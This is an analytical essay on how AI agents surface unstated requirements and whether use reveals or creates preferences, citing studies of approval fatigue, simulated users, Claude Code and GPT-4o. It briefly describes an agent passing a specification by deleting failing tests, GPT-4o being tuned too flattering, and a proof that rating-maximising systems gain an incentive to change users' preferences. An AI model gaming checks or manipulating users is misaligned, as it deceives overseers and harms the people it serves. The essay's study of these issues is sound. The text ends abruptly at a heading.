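Mozannar and colleagues illustrate what a plan can reveal with a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might sensibly plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft officially sells the charger. She would probably not have thought to mention this until she saw "Amazon" in the plan. The researchers tried the system with simulated users and ran a qualitative study with people. They admit that nobody has a reliable signal for when to interrupt a user, and they arrived at their own rule through informal use.

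A draft shows the result itself before anything depends on it. In a reversible trial run, the agent does the real work, but people can undo it. Each method can reveal some kinds of missing requirements better than others.

| Method | Unspoken | Unrecognised | Use-created | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes, if the agent asks about the right thing | Only if the agent has noticed the difficulty | No | Only if the user has heard about it |
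| Plan | Yes, if a step conflicts with what she knows | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if the user has heard about it |
| Draft | Yes, including ones she can't describe | Often, if it uses real data | Only wants that form at first sight | Rarely |
| Reversible trial run | Yes | Yes, if the awkward case comes up | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Only if the change happens during the trial |

The agent that filled the empty slots in Thursday's schedule booked patients into four lunch breaks. It could have asked whether any slots should stay empty, but an agent that knew to ask this would already have almost solved the problem. Showing the manager a plan to "fill every slot between nine and five" might have reminded her of lunch. A draft of the schedule would have shown her patients' names at half past twelve. It might also have shown her that the twins were listed as one child, a problem that neither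 she nor the agent would have raised in conversation.

Seeing drafts can lead people to want a few new things, since their standards often shift as they judge examples. But the receptionists came to want distances through weeks of filling gaps, so only a trial run that long could have produced that request.

Trial runs also carry the most risk, because the agent can cancel a booking in the database but can't unsend the text message that told a patient to come. To avoid this, it would have to hold the messages back, but then the receptionists wouldn't learn how patients react to them.

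The agent can instead state its assumption and carry on, which takes less of the user's time. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' reactions to vague requests as asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of noticing. A statement such as "I have left lunch breaks empty" takes three seconds to read. Stating an assumption works well when the user can easily reverse the result, but she may not read it until the agent has finished.

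### Approval without reading

The average time with the 6-minute preview was 8 minutes because the manager judged it correctly 95% of the time. If she stops reading and approves everything, she is right only when the agent guessed right, and the average rises to 6 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 minutes, which is longer than with no preview.

Asking questions can make people read less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others got an answer straight away. Every decision came with three fixed requirements. Of the three answers each person saw, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who preferred to install the lock herself might get a self-installation plan that took two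 weeks, although the brief said one week.

People who had answered questions about their preferences were more satisfied and spent 55 seconds reading a response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses they saw matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's responses matched preferences chosen at random.

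A better fit is only part of the explanation. Being asked about installation also seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it. Among people who had answered questions, 23% of responses with an error in a part the questions had covered led to a request that named the error, compared with 37% when the error was in a part the questions hadn't covered. The harm may still be small compared with the benefit of asking. If one answer in ten contained such an error and accepting it wasted 40 minutes, this difference would add about half a minute of wasted time per question on average, while a question can save 14 minutes.

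The problem is worse with agents that ask permission for every action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

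*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and not from growing trust. A firm that treats its approval log as a record of what users want would make a mistake similar to Bing's when it counted searches. But people who routinely approve actions may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

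Showing users fewer approval prompts, with more information in each, should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where they can do little damage, cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The paper also finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command.

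### Simulated users who already know what they want

Most of these tests use simulated users because they are cheap and always available. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has more than 400 test scenarios in which GPT-4o plays a traveller with a hidden list of preferences. The traveller reveals a preference only indirectly, either when the agent asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight says that she keeps a tight schedule and likes to minimise transit time.

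When the agents could recommend only one option of each type, such as one flight and one hotel, Claude 4 Sonnet's questions drew out the most preferences, 26%. GPT-4o's recommendations scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.33 out of 1. When agents could recommend several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it learned fewer preferences. Offering a choice can thus make up for not asking if the user can recognise the best option, as was assumed in the test.

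Everything on the traveller's list existed before the conversation began, so in the terms used for the clinic, all her missing requirements are unspoken. An agent gets credit for uncovering them, but not for showing her something that would make a real traveller want a different kind of holiday, because the simulation can't add requirements to the list. *SWE-Clar* (2026) takes its 100 tasks from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000, but it has the same limit because it fixes the simulated client's requirements and the acceptance tests before any agent starts work.

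*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reproduces a session in which a real user setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted a Colombian one called Salomé. After trying it and reporting problems, the user asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated version of this user asked for the later choice as soon as voices came up, skipping the trial that had led the real user to it. An agent tested on this simulated user would learn that people can say at the start which voice they want.

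Some newer simulators let preferences appear during the conversation. In *AcCoRD* (2026), the simulated shopper mentions certain preferences only when the agent raises a particular feature. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences, and its simulator tracks preferences that change during the conversation. But the item the simulated user is looking for is fixed from the start. Designers could also script a complete change of mind at the tenth turn. The test would show how well an agent handles wants that form the way the designers assume, which may be useful, but it couldn't show whether people's wants form that way.

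Simulated users also differ from people in simpler ways. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases about twice as often. Simulated users are still good enough to test whether an agent notices a missing error message, which is all Vijayvargiya and colleagues wanted to test with theirs.

The studies with real people were short. Conversations in the CollabLLM study averaged 28 minutes, and participants in *Is That Clear?* typically finished in 17 minutes. One person said that CollabLLM was good at "making you think of things you never thought of", which could describe a forgotten wish or a new one. Records of ordinary work cover more varied situations, but somebody has to sort new requirements from other reasons for a correction. *SWE-chat* (2026) includes a session in which a person asked a coding agent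 to update a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent began installing software. The person stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the agent had made a mistake and the requirement was not new. In another session, the user threw out work the agent had saved and asked for a completely different approach. The user may have wanted something new, or may have wanted it all along without mentioning it.

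## How working with AI agents changes what people want from them

The claim that working with an AI agent changes what people want from it means that, after a period of use, they delegate different tasks, give the agent a different amount of freedom, and judge its work by different standards. The clinic's practice manager might begin by having her agent draft reminder messages and reading each one before it goes out. Six months later, the agent might rearrange the doctors' schedules overnight, while she checks only the appointments it moved and expects a reason for each move.

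If using the agent caused this, it is a turn of the task–artifact cycle. But a better model may have come out that can handle schedules the old one would have ruined. The clinic may have taken on another doctor, which created more rescheduling. Or a new manager may have taken over who delegated freely from her first day. Use changed what the manager wants from the agent only if she is the same person and learned something by working with it. A study of delegation therefore has to separate four possible causes: the model improved, the user learned, the work changed, or the users are different people.

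### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. By default the user has to approve each action, but she can switch on automatic approval for everything. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, rising from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

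These figures fit the story about the practice manager, but they don't show that anybody changed. Everyone has a first few sessions, but only heavy users reach 750, and they may have been more willing to let an agent run from the start. Someone who signed up in September and reached her 750th session in January was also using the agent after a new model, Opus 4.5, came out in November. Anthropic itself mentions two other possible explanations, the default setting and experienced users taking on harder tasks. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would rule out differences between users, but not the other explanations.

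Anthropic has some evidence that better models are not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth instead of jumping with each new model. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth rise. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so this evidence concerns only the longest one in a thousand turns.

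Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% the user changed the requirements mid-task. If the 5% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to change a requirement about once in 220 turns. This low rate leaves out users who waited for the agent to finish and then asked for something different. Much of the missing context was probably unstated requirements.

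### Work that nobody would have done

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August that year. The staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Since they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, this would be about a sixth of everything they did. Their examples included interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand.

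Most of these wants seem to predate the agents. Engineers surely knew that a dashboard would be handy and that badly structured code was annoying, but doing anything about either had not been worth their time. Brooks's payroll buyers dropped their specialised requirements when custom software became expensive compared with the computer. Anthropic's staff seem to have done the reverse, returning to requirements they had dropped when programming began to take less work. Researchers reading a log of requests would mistake these for new requirements unless they also had a dated list of the jobs the team had postponed.

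The transcripts show a clearer change in delegation. Over the six months, the share in which staff had Claude build new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share for design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The longest unbroken run of actions in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. One engineer compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. The comparison suggests that people learned to rely on the tool, though improvements in the tool would have had the same effect. More than half the staff still said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

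Anthropic was again reporting on its own product, and this time on its own employees. They filled in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which starts with a question about the person's name, followed by one about how much they used AI twelve months earlier. Employees of an AI company may well remember a larger change in their AI use than there was.

### Twice the output and too few reviewers

Outside researchers studying a company that only buys AI coding tools have less reason to overpraise them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.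 The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Staff changes do not explain this, because the 246 developers active throughout increased their output 2.3 times. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use.

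Learning is only one possible explanation for a gain that grows with use. Productive developers also accumulate use faster, and three new models came out while the whole company was using the tools more. To test whether they could isolate the effect of new models, the researchers pretended that one had been released in August 2025. This fictitious release appeared to matter as much as the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice.

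| Other explanation | Can the Claude Code usage data rule it out? | Can Anthropic's staff study? | Can He and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | No | No | No |
| The work changed | No | No | Only changes that affected everybody |
| The users are different people | No | In the survey, but not in the transcripts | Yes |

Researchers could test this better by randomly giving several hundred beginners either an older or a newer model. Three months later, they would give both groups, and a new group of beginners, the same tasks with the same model. If the experienced users delegated more than the new beginners, they would have learned to do so. A difference between the two experienced groups would show that people's expectations depend on which model they started with.

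He and colleagues measured developers' output rather than what they wanted from agents, but the figures show how much work the developers delegated. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from nearly zero to about 90%. Reviewing became the bottleneck, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and automated tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

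The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with at least one written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Lack of time is a better explanation than lower standards, because the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not much evidence about whether the code is hard to maintain.

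Averages over pull requests can also mislead, because a few people may submit many of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects from 224 organisations, humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people more than how most developers treat AI-written code.

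### The model OpenAI took away

OpenAI learned of one requirement by removing older models from ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, it began replacing them with GPT-5. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the older models disappeared from an ordinary account as soon as it received GPT-5. They included GPT-4o, which an update in April had made too flattering.

The next day Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying customers could choose it, and he promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as saying that the company had "underestimated" how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even if GPT-5 was better in most ways. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5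 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he told reporters the company had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

OpenAI's extensive data on how people used GPT-4o could not show what they would miss if it were removed, because it had been the default and most people had used it without choosing it. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move particular uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

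*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep a ChatGPT model. About 13% described depending on the model for work, about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it, and 6.3% did both. Some people had learned its quirks and built their working procedures around its outputs, so they relied on behaviour that nobody had promised them, as Hyrum's law predicts. These shares don't represent ChatGPT's customers as a whole, because people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

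The need for notice was a different kind of requirement, one that OpenAI had failed to recognise. The company knew that people used its models for work, and firms commonly warn customers before withdrawing a product, so it could have anticipated this need before removing GPT-4o. Users' attachment to GPT-4o's style was harder to foresee, but OpenAI could have discovered it with less disruption by hiding the model from a few thousand randomly chosen users for a week and giving them a button to bring it back.

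OpenAI says the complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers and did not say whether the percentage counted users without access. Roytburg had reported 700 million weekly users the previous August, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

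Low use may not have been the only reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and that over 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it. A company can have good reason to withdraw a product even after it discovers that people depend on it.

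Fifteen days was not obviously the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. OpenAI has since given longer notice. Its *Model Release Notes* show that in May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90.

### Writing the new requirement down

*Temporal logic* is a formal language that adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that one formula can describe everything a program does from start to finish. Suppose the firm that makes the clinic's program gives a coding agent a task with this specification: eventually the tests pass, and no file outside the project ever changes. If p stands for "the tests pass" and q for "a file outside the project changes", the specification is

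F p ∧ G ¬q

F means "at some point", G means "at every point", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A computer can check whether a record of the agent's actions satisfies the formula.

The agent finishes overnight. It has rewritten 6,000 lines in a single pull request, the tests pass, and nothing outside the project has changed, so it has met the specification. The lead developer, who has to approve the work, finds that she cannot possibly read it all before Friday. She adds a demand that every change must be small enough to review, which she takes to mean at most 200 lines. If s stands for "the agent submits a change" and r for "that change has at most 200 lines", the specification becomes

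F p ∧ G ¬q ∧ G (s → r)

where the arrow means "if … then". The same night's work now fails. Temporal logic could express the new clause without any new symbols for time, but it could not have supplied the clause. The original formula allows changes of 20 lines and of 6,000 equally, and nothing in it mentions reviewers. Somebody had to find out that reviewing was the constraint.

An experienced lead developer might have known beforehand that she wanted the agent to keep its changes small, because programmers have long advised one another to do so. For her, the requirement would have been unspoken. It might not have existed before the agent arrived on a team whose members had always written code slowly enough for their colleagues to keep up.

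The developer could have found other gaps by reading the specification carefully, without running the agent. F p is true even if the tests pass once at midnight and fail again by one o'clock. The developer should have written F G p, which requires that the tests eventually pass and keep passing. The agent could also satisfy either formula by deleting the failing tests, since those files are inside the project.

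The new clause is only a guess at what the developer needs. An agent could split its 6,000 lines into thirty changes of 200 lines and leave her with just as much to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request was 61 lines in April 2026, up from 35. Most would have passed a 200-line limit, but there were too many to review. A limit on how many changes can await review at once might have helped more, but the company could have learned that only from its backlog.

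### Who may change an instruction

If people will keep changing a specification, the agent needs a rule for whose changes to follow. OpenAI's release notes describe an order of authority in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Since September 2025, the order has been root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines. If the clinic's firm builds an agent on such a model, the firm, as developer, can forbid the agent to show one patient another patient's notes, and a receptionist, as a user, can't lift the ban.

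This order does not settle a disagreement within the clinic, because the practice manager and the receptionists are all users. If a receptionist tells the agent to book over lunch on Thursday, the agent needs to know whether the manager lets her make exceptions, so the clinic has to decide that and tell the agent. An e-mail from a patient claiming that the doctor agreed to see him at one o'clock does not change the rule, but it may be a good reason to ask.

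The agent should not quietly change the rules itself either. In March the manager tells it to show her every text message before sending. By September she has approved 400 in a row, most within two seconds. She may no longer need the rule, but she may also have stopped reading the messages, or still want the chance to catch one that would upset somebody. The agent should keep showing her the messages and suggest a change, for example by asking whether it may send routine reminders on its own. Her answer would also give the clinic a dated record of what she now wants.

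A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person on the same subject, but people often forget what they said before. If a manager tells an agent in March to keep her lunch hour free, then writes "Fill every slot on Thursday" in September, she probably still wants lunch free. The agent can follow both instructions by filling every slot except lunch and telling her so. If it cannot follow both, it should ask her, unless she could easily undo a mistake.

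Acting on a new restriction at once is usually safer than acting on a permission the agent has only inferred. If the agent wrongly holds back a batch of reminders, the clinic loses some time, but sending the batch by mistake may confuse 300 patients. However, if a burst pipe closes the clinic, an agent that still waits for approval of every message may let patients travel there for nothing.

Instructions are easier to retire when people record the reason for them. If the clinic manager only tells the agent "Never book anyone between 12:30 and 1:30," the agent can't tell when the rule has stopped making sense, and it may survive for years, like the obsolete functions Campbell described. If she adds that the doctors all eat together then, and two of them later start eating at two, the agent has a reason to ask whether she wants to change the rule.

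## Whether use reveals a preference or creates one

The clinic's practice manager has approved her agent's text messages for six months and is now willing to let it send routine reminders without her review. Perhaps she never wanted to read them and only needed to learn that the agent made few mistakes. Or perhaps approving messages quickly for so long has made her care less about what patients receive.

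If she never wanted to read them, she had a *latent preference*, one that a person has but has not stated or noticed, and using the system provided information about it. If approving changed what she cares about, she has a *constructed preference*, one that a person forms while choosing or using something and that depends on how they do so.

The dispute matters mainly because it affects how far a firm can treat users' later satisfaction as evidence that it built the right product. That satisfaction is good evidence if use only reveals what people already wanted. But if use also creates wants, the firm has partly produced the satisfaction it is measuring, and a different product might have satisfied the same people equally well.

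Both views can be true of a single request. Using the system made the receptionists want distances, but their underlying aim, to fill gaps, was years old. The question is harder when people's aims change, or when they weigh those aims differently.

### Two bets worth nine chips

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews decades of experiments in which people's answers about which of two things they preferred changed with how they were asked. If a person prefers one thing to another, her answer should stay the same.

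In one experiment, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, each pair made up of a safe bet and a long shot. In a typical pair, the safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets return nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they were asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, as did 87% of the people who had chosen the safe bet.

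Two economists, Grether and Plott, ran experiments in 1979 to discredit this result, and tested whether people were behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later work traced most of them to people overpricing the long shot, apparently because setting a price in dollars draws attention to the size of a dollar prize. When the prizes were instead cinema passes, restaurant dinners and the like, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

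Reversals also occur outside gambling. When researchers asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The clinic's analyst could similarly get opposite answers from the manager by asking which of two features matters more and then what she would pay for each.

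Slovic concludes that people facing important, complicated or unfamiliar decisions construct their preferences on the spot rather than consulting a master list. But preference reversals, in which people's choices change with how they are asked, don't establish this alone. People could have stable preferences that the questions measure badly, just as a bad bathroom scale can give a different reading when you lean forwards even though your weight hasn't changed. Slovic also reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The practice may have helped people find out what they wanted, or it may only have taught them to give consistent answers.

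### A keyboard for $16 or $56

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

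The researchers call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. People know which of two things they like better, but the amount they will pay is partly arbitrary. Their later answers are so consistent with the first that together they look like a settled preference.

The students might not have known what keyboards cost. Ariely and colleagues therefore tested something with no market price, a high-pitched scream lasting 30 seconds. They first asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the payment they would want for hearing more of it. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, and the averages did not converge over nine rounds. If software is similar, more use will not necessarily correct a preference that began by accident.

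In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, with hypothetical offers that either rose from 10 to 90 cents or fell from 90 to 10. For the last noise, people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63, although they had just considered an offer of 10. People who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, so the first offer influenced both groups more than the latest one did.

The same paper contains good evidence for latent preferences. Ninety students considered whether they would listen to longer noises for a sum taken from their social security numbers, then named their own price. Students with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76. They then ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or running out of toothpaste at night. The ranking had no detectable correlation with the original number (−0.096),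 so the digits apparently changed what students charged for the noise but not how much they disliked it. With 90 students, a weak relation could have gone undetected, but probably not a strong one.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect on prices. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), asking a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price did not shift their valuations. A team led by Maniadis said that it had failed to replicate the original study, but *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, argues that the team's results were entirely consistent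 with it. Irrelevant numbers reliably shift people's guesses about facts, but how far they shift what people will pay for a keyboard is much less certain, and a threefold difference is probably far from typical.

### Simonson's pillow

Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that the way a choice is presented often influences it. But he argues that much of the evidence for constructed preferences shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper cannot tell from the word "medium" whether she will like a pillow, and seeing it between a soft one and a firm one may push her towards it. After sleeping on it for a week, she knows whether she likes it, and a different display would not have changed how her neck feels.

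*The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, a commentary on his article, also argues that experimenters have often used methods that make construction as likely as possible at the expense of realism, and that people have "dormant" preferences that deserve study in their own right. Someone defending the latent view would say that accountants had a dormant preference before VisiCalc.

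*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that his idea of an inherent preference is unclear, and that preferences can be stable even if people constructed them. It adds that context can affect an experience as well as people's predictions of it. For example, someone who paid a lot for a pillow may sleep better on it.

The complaint about clarity is fair, because if every want that appears later counts as having been dormant, no observation could show that use created one. Simonson's view is strongest where a fact independent of a person's opinions, such as the shape of their neck, determines what will suit them. No such fact determines the keyboard's price, and most software requirements fall between these two cases.

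### Reasons, sour grapes and experiences that change people

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few trials, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed immediately in only about 13% of these trials. A looser count that included people who voiced suspicions later came to about a quarter. Many people explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected, and some of them mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

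This finding means that a sincere explanation is poor evidence of what somebody wanted earlier. A receptionist who says "I always wanted to see the distances" may be explaining the wish in the only way that now makes sense to her. But the participants in the experiment were choosing between strangers' faces, and nothing depended on their choice, whereas receptionists would notice if someone swapped the program for the old paper diary.

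In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people adjust, without realising it, to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. This is another reason to distrust users' contentment with a system. Receptionists who have used a slow program for ten years, for example, may say they like the pause between patients. Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by what happens when the available options change. An adaptive preference tends to change back, whereas a person who has learned from trying both options keeps her new opinion.

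The philosopher L. A. Paul described a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, can teach people something no description could have conveyed and also change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience cannot consult her future preferences, because she doesn't yet know what having them will be like, and consulting her present ones seems to ignore the person she will become, who will live with the result. Booking software transforms hardly anyone in this sense, but a year of daily conversation with an artificial companion might.

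### Three tests

One test is to describe a feature to users before they have it and ask whether they want it. If the analyst describes the distances before installation and the receptionist says she would like them, she may have had the wish already. But the description may have planted the wish, or she may be agreeing out of politeness. To check for this, the analyst could include plausible features that no clinic has ever asked for. If 70% of receptionists say they want distances and 65% say they want an invented feature, their answers are very weak evidence of an existing wish. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the receptionist may have imagined the feature badly, like the shopper reading "medium" on a label.

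Another test is whether a different system would have made people want something different. The experiment with social security numbers was a small version of this test, since chance alone decided which figure each student considered. A firm could assign different programs to clinics at random and compare what the staff ask for a year later. Different requests would show that the design had influenced what staff wanted, though perhaps only by offering different ways to reach the same goal. If every clinic wants the same thing, the cause may be a feature that all the programs share.

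The firm could also withdraw the system and see whether the want persists. Simon et al. (2008) refer in their title to the "transience" of constructed preferences, and a want that fades within days was probably a product of the occasion. But Ariely and colleagues think that a valuation becomes "imprinted" once somebody has acted on it, so an accidental preference can also last. The subscribers who demanded GPT-4o back still wanted its warmth after OpenAI withdrew it, but this doesn't show that they wanted that warmth before they used the model. A latent want can also disappear if people give up on what they can't have. Withdrawal can therefore help a firm decide what to build by separating lasting wants from passing ones, but it cannot show where a lasting want came from.

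### One receptionist in two lives

Suppose we could copy the clinic and its receptionist the night before installation. In one copy, the program lists cancellations and the receptionist telephones patients to fill them. In the other, the program texts everybody on the waiting list when a slot opens and gives it to the first patient who answers.

A year later, the receptionist with the list wants it to show distances. Her double wants the program to stop texting people who have already been beaten to a slot three times. The requests differ, but both women may want to fill gaps quickly and fairly.

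Now each tries the other's program until she is as quick with it as with her own. If both settle on the same one for the same reasons, each probably hadn't fully understood what suited her. If each goes back to her own, their different experiences have given them different preferences. One may have come to value talking to patients, while the other, who has hardly spoken to a waiting patient all year, values a quiet desk.

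Someone who believes in latent preferences could reply that the original receptionist would have preferred one of the two lives if she had been fully informed about both. But to be fully informed, she would have to live both, one after the other. The reply succeeds if she would prefer the same life whichever she lived first. If the order mattered, as it did with the noises, it is hard to see what further fact could make either verdict her real preference.

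A firm can approximate this by giving half its clinics the list first and the texts second, and the other half the reverse. It would learn whether order matters on average, though not for any particular receptionist.

### When the reward function changes

AI researchers face a practical version of this dispute, because they train systems to satisfy preferences that the systems can alter. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give it a mathematical form. (Micah Carroll, then at Berkeley, is not the John Carroll of the task–artifact cycle.)

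Engineers commonly describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores each step. The system looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic reward* version, which they write as

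⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward function she has in state θ. T gives the probability that an action both takes the world from one state to another and takes the person from θ to θ′. If no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

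The ambiguity arises even in a small example. Each month, an assistant can give a user either brief answers or companionship. At first, she values a month of brief answers at 5 and a month of companionship at 3. A month of brief answers leaves these values unchanged, but a month of companionship permanently changes them to 2 and 8, respectively.

The assistant should be brief if it goes by her initial values, because she values brevity at 5 and companionship at 3. It should keep her company if it goes by the values she would hold at the end of the month, because she would then value companionship at 8, whereas after a month of brevity she would value brevity at only 5. Better predictions would not help the assistant choose, because it already knows exactly how she will change.

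How far ahead the assistant plans also matters. Suppose it tries to maximise the ratings she gives as each month goes by. Over one month, brevity wins by 5 to 3. Over two, companionship wins by 3 + 8 = 11 to 5 + 5 = 10. Over n months, companionship totals 8n − 5 and brevity 5n, so companionship gains three points on brevity each month. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises her ratings as they arrive, and plans far enough ahead, will have an incentive to change her.

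### Eight standards and the objections to them

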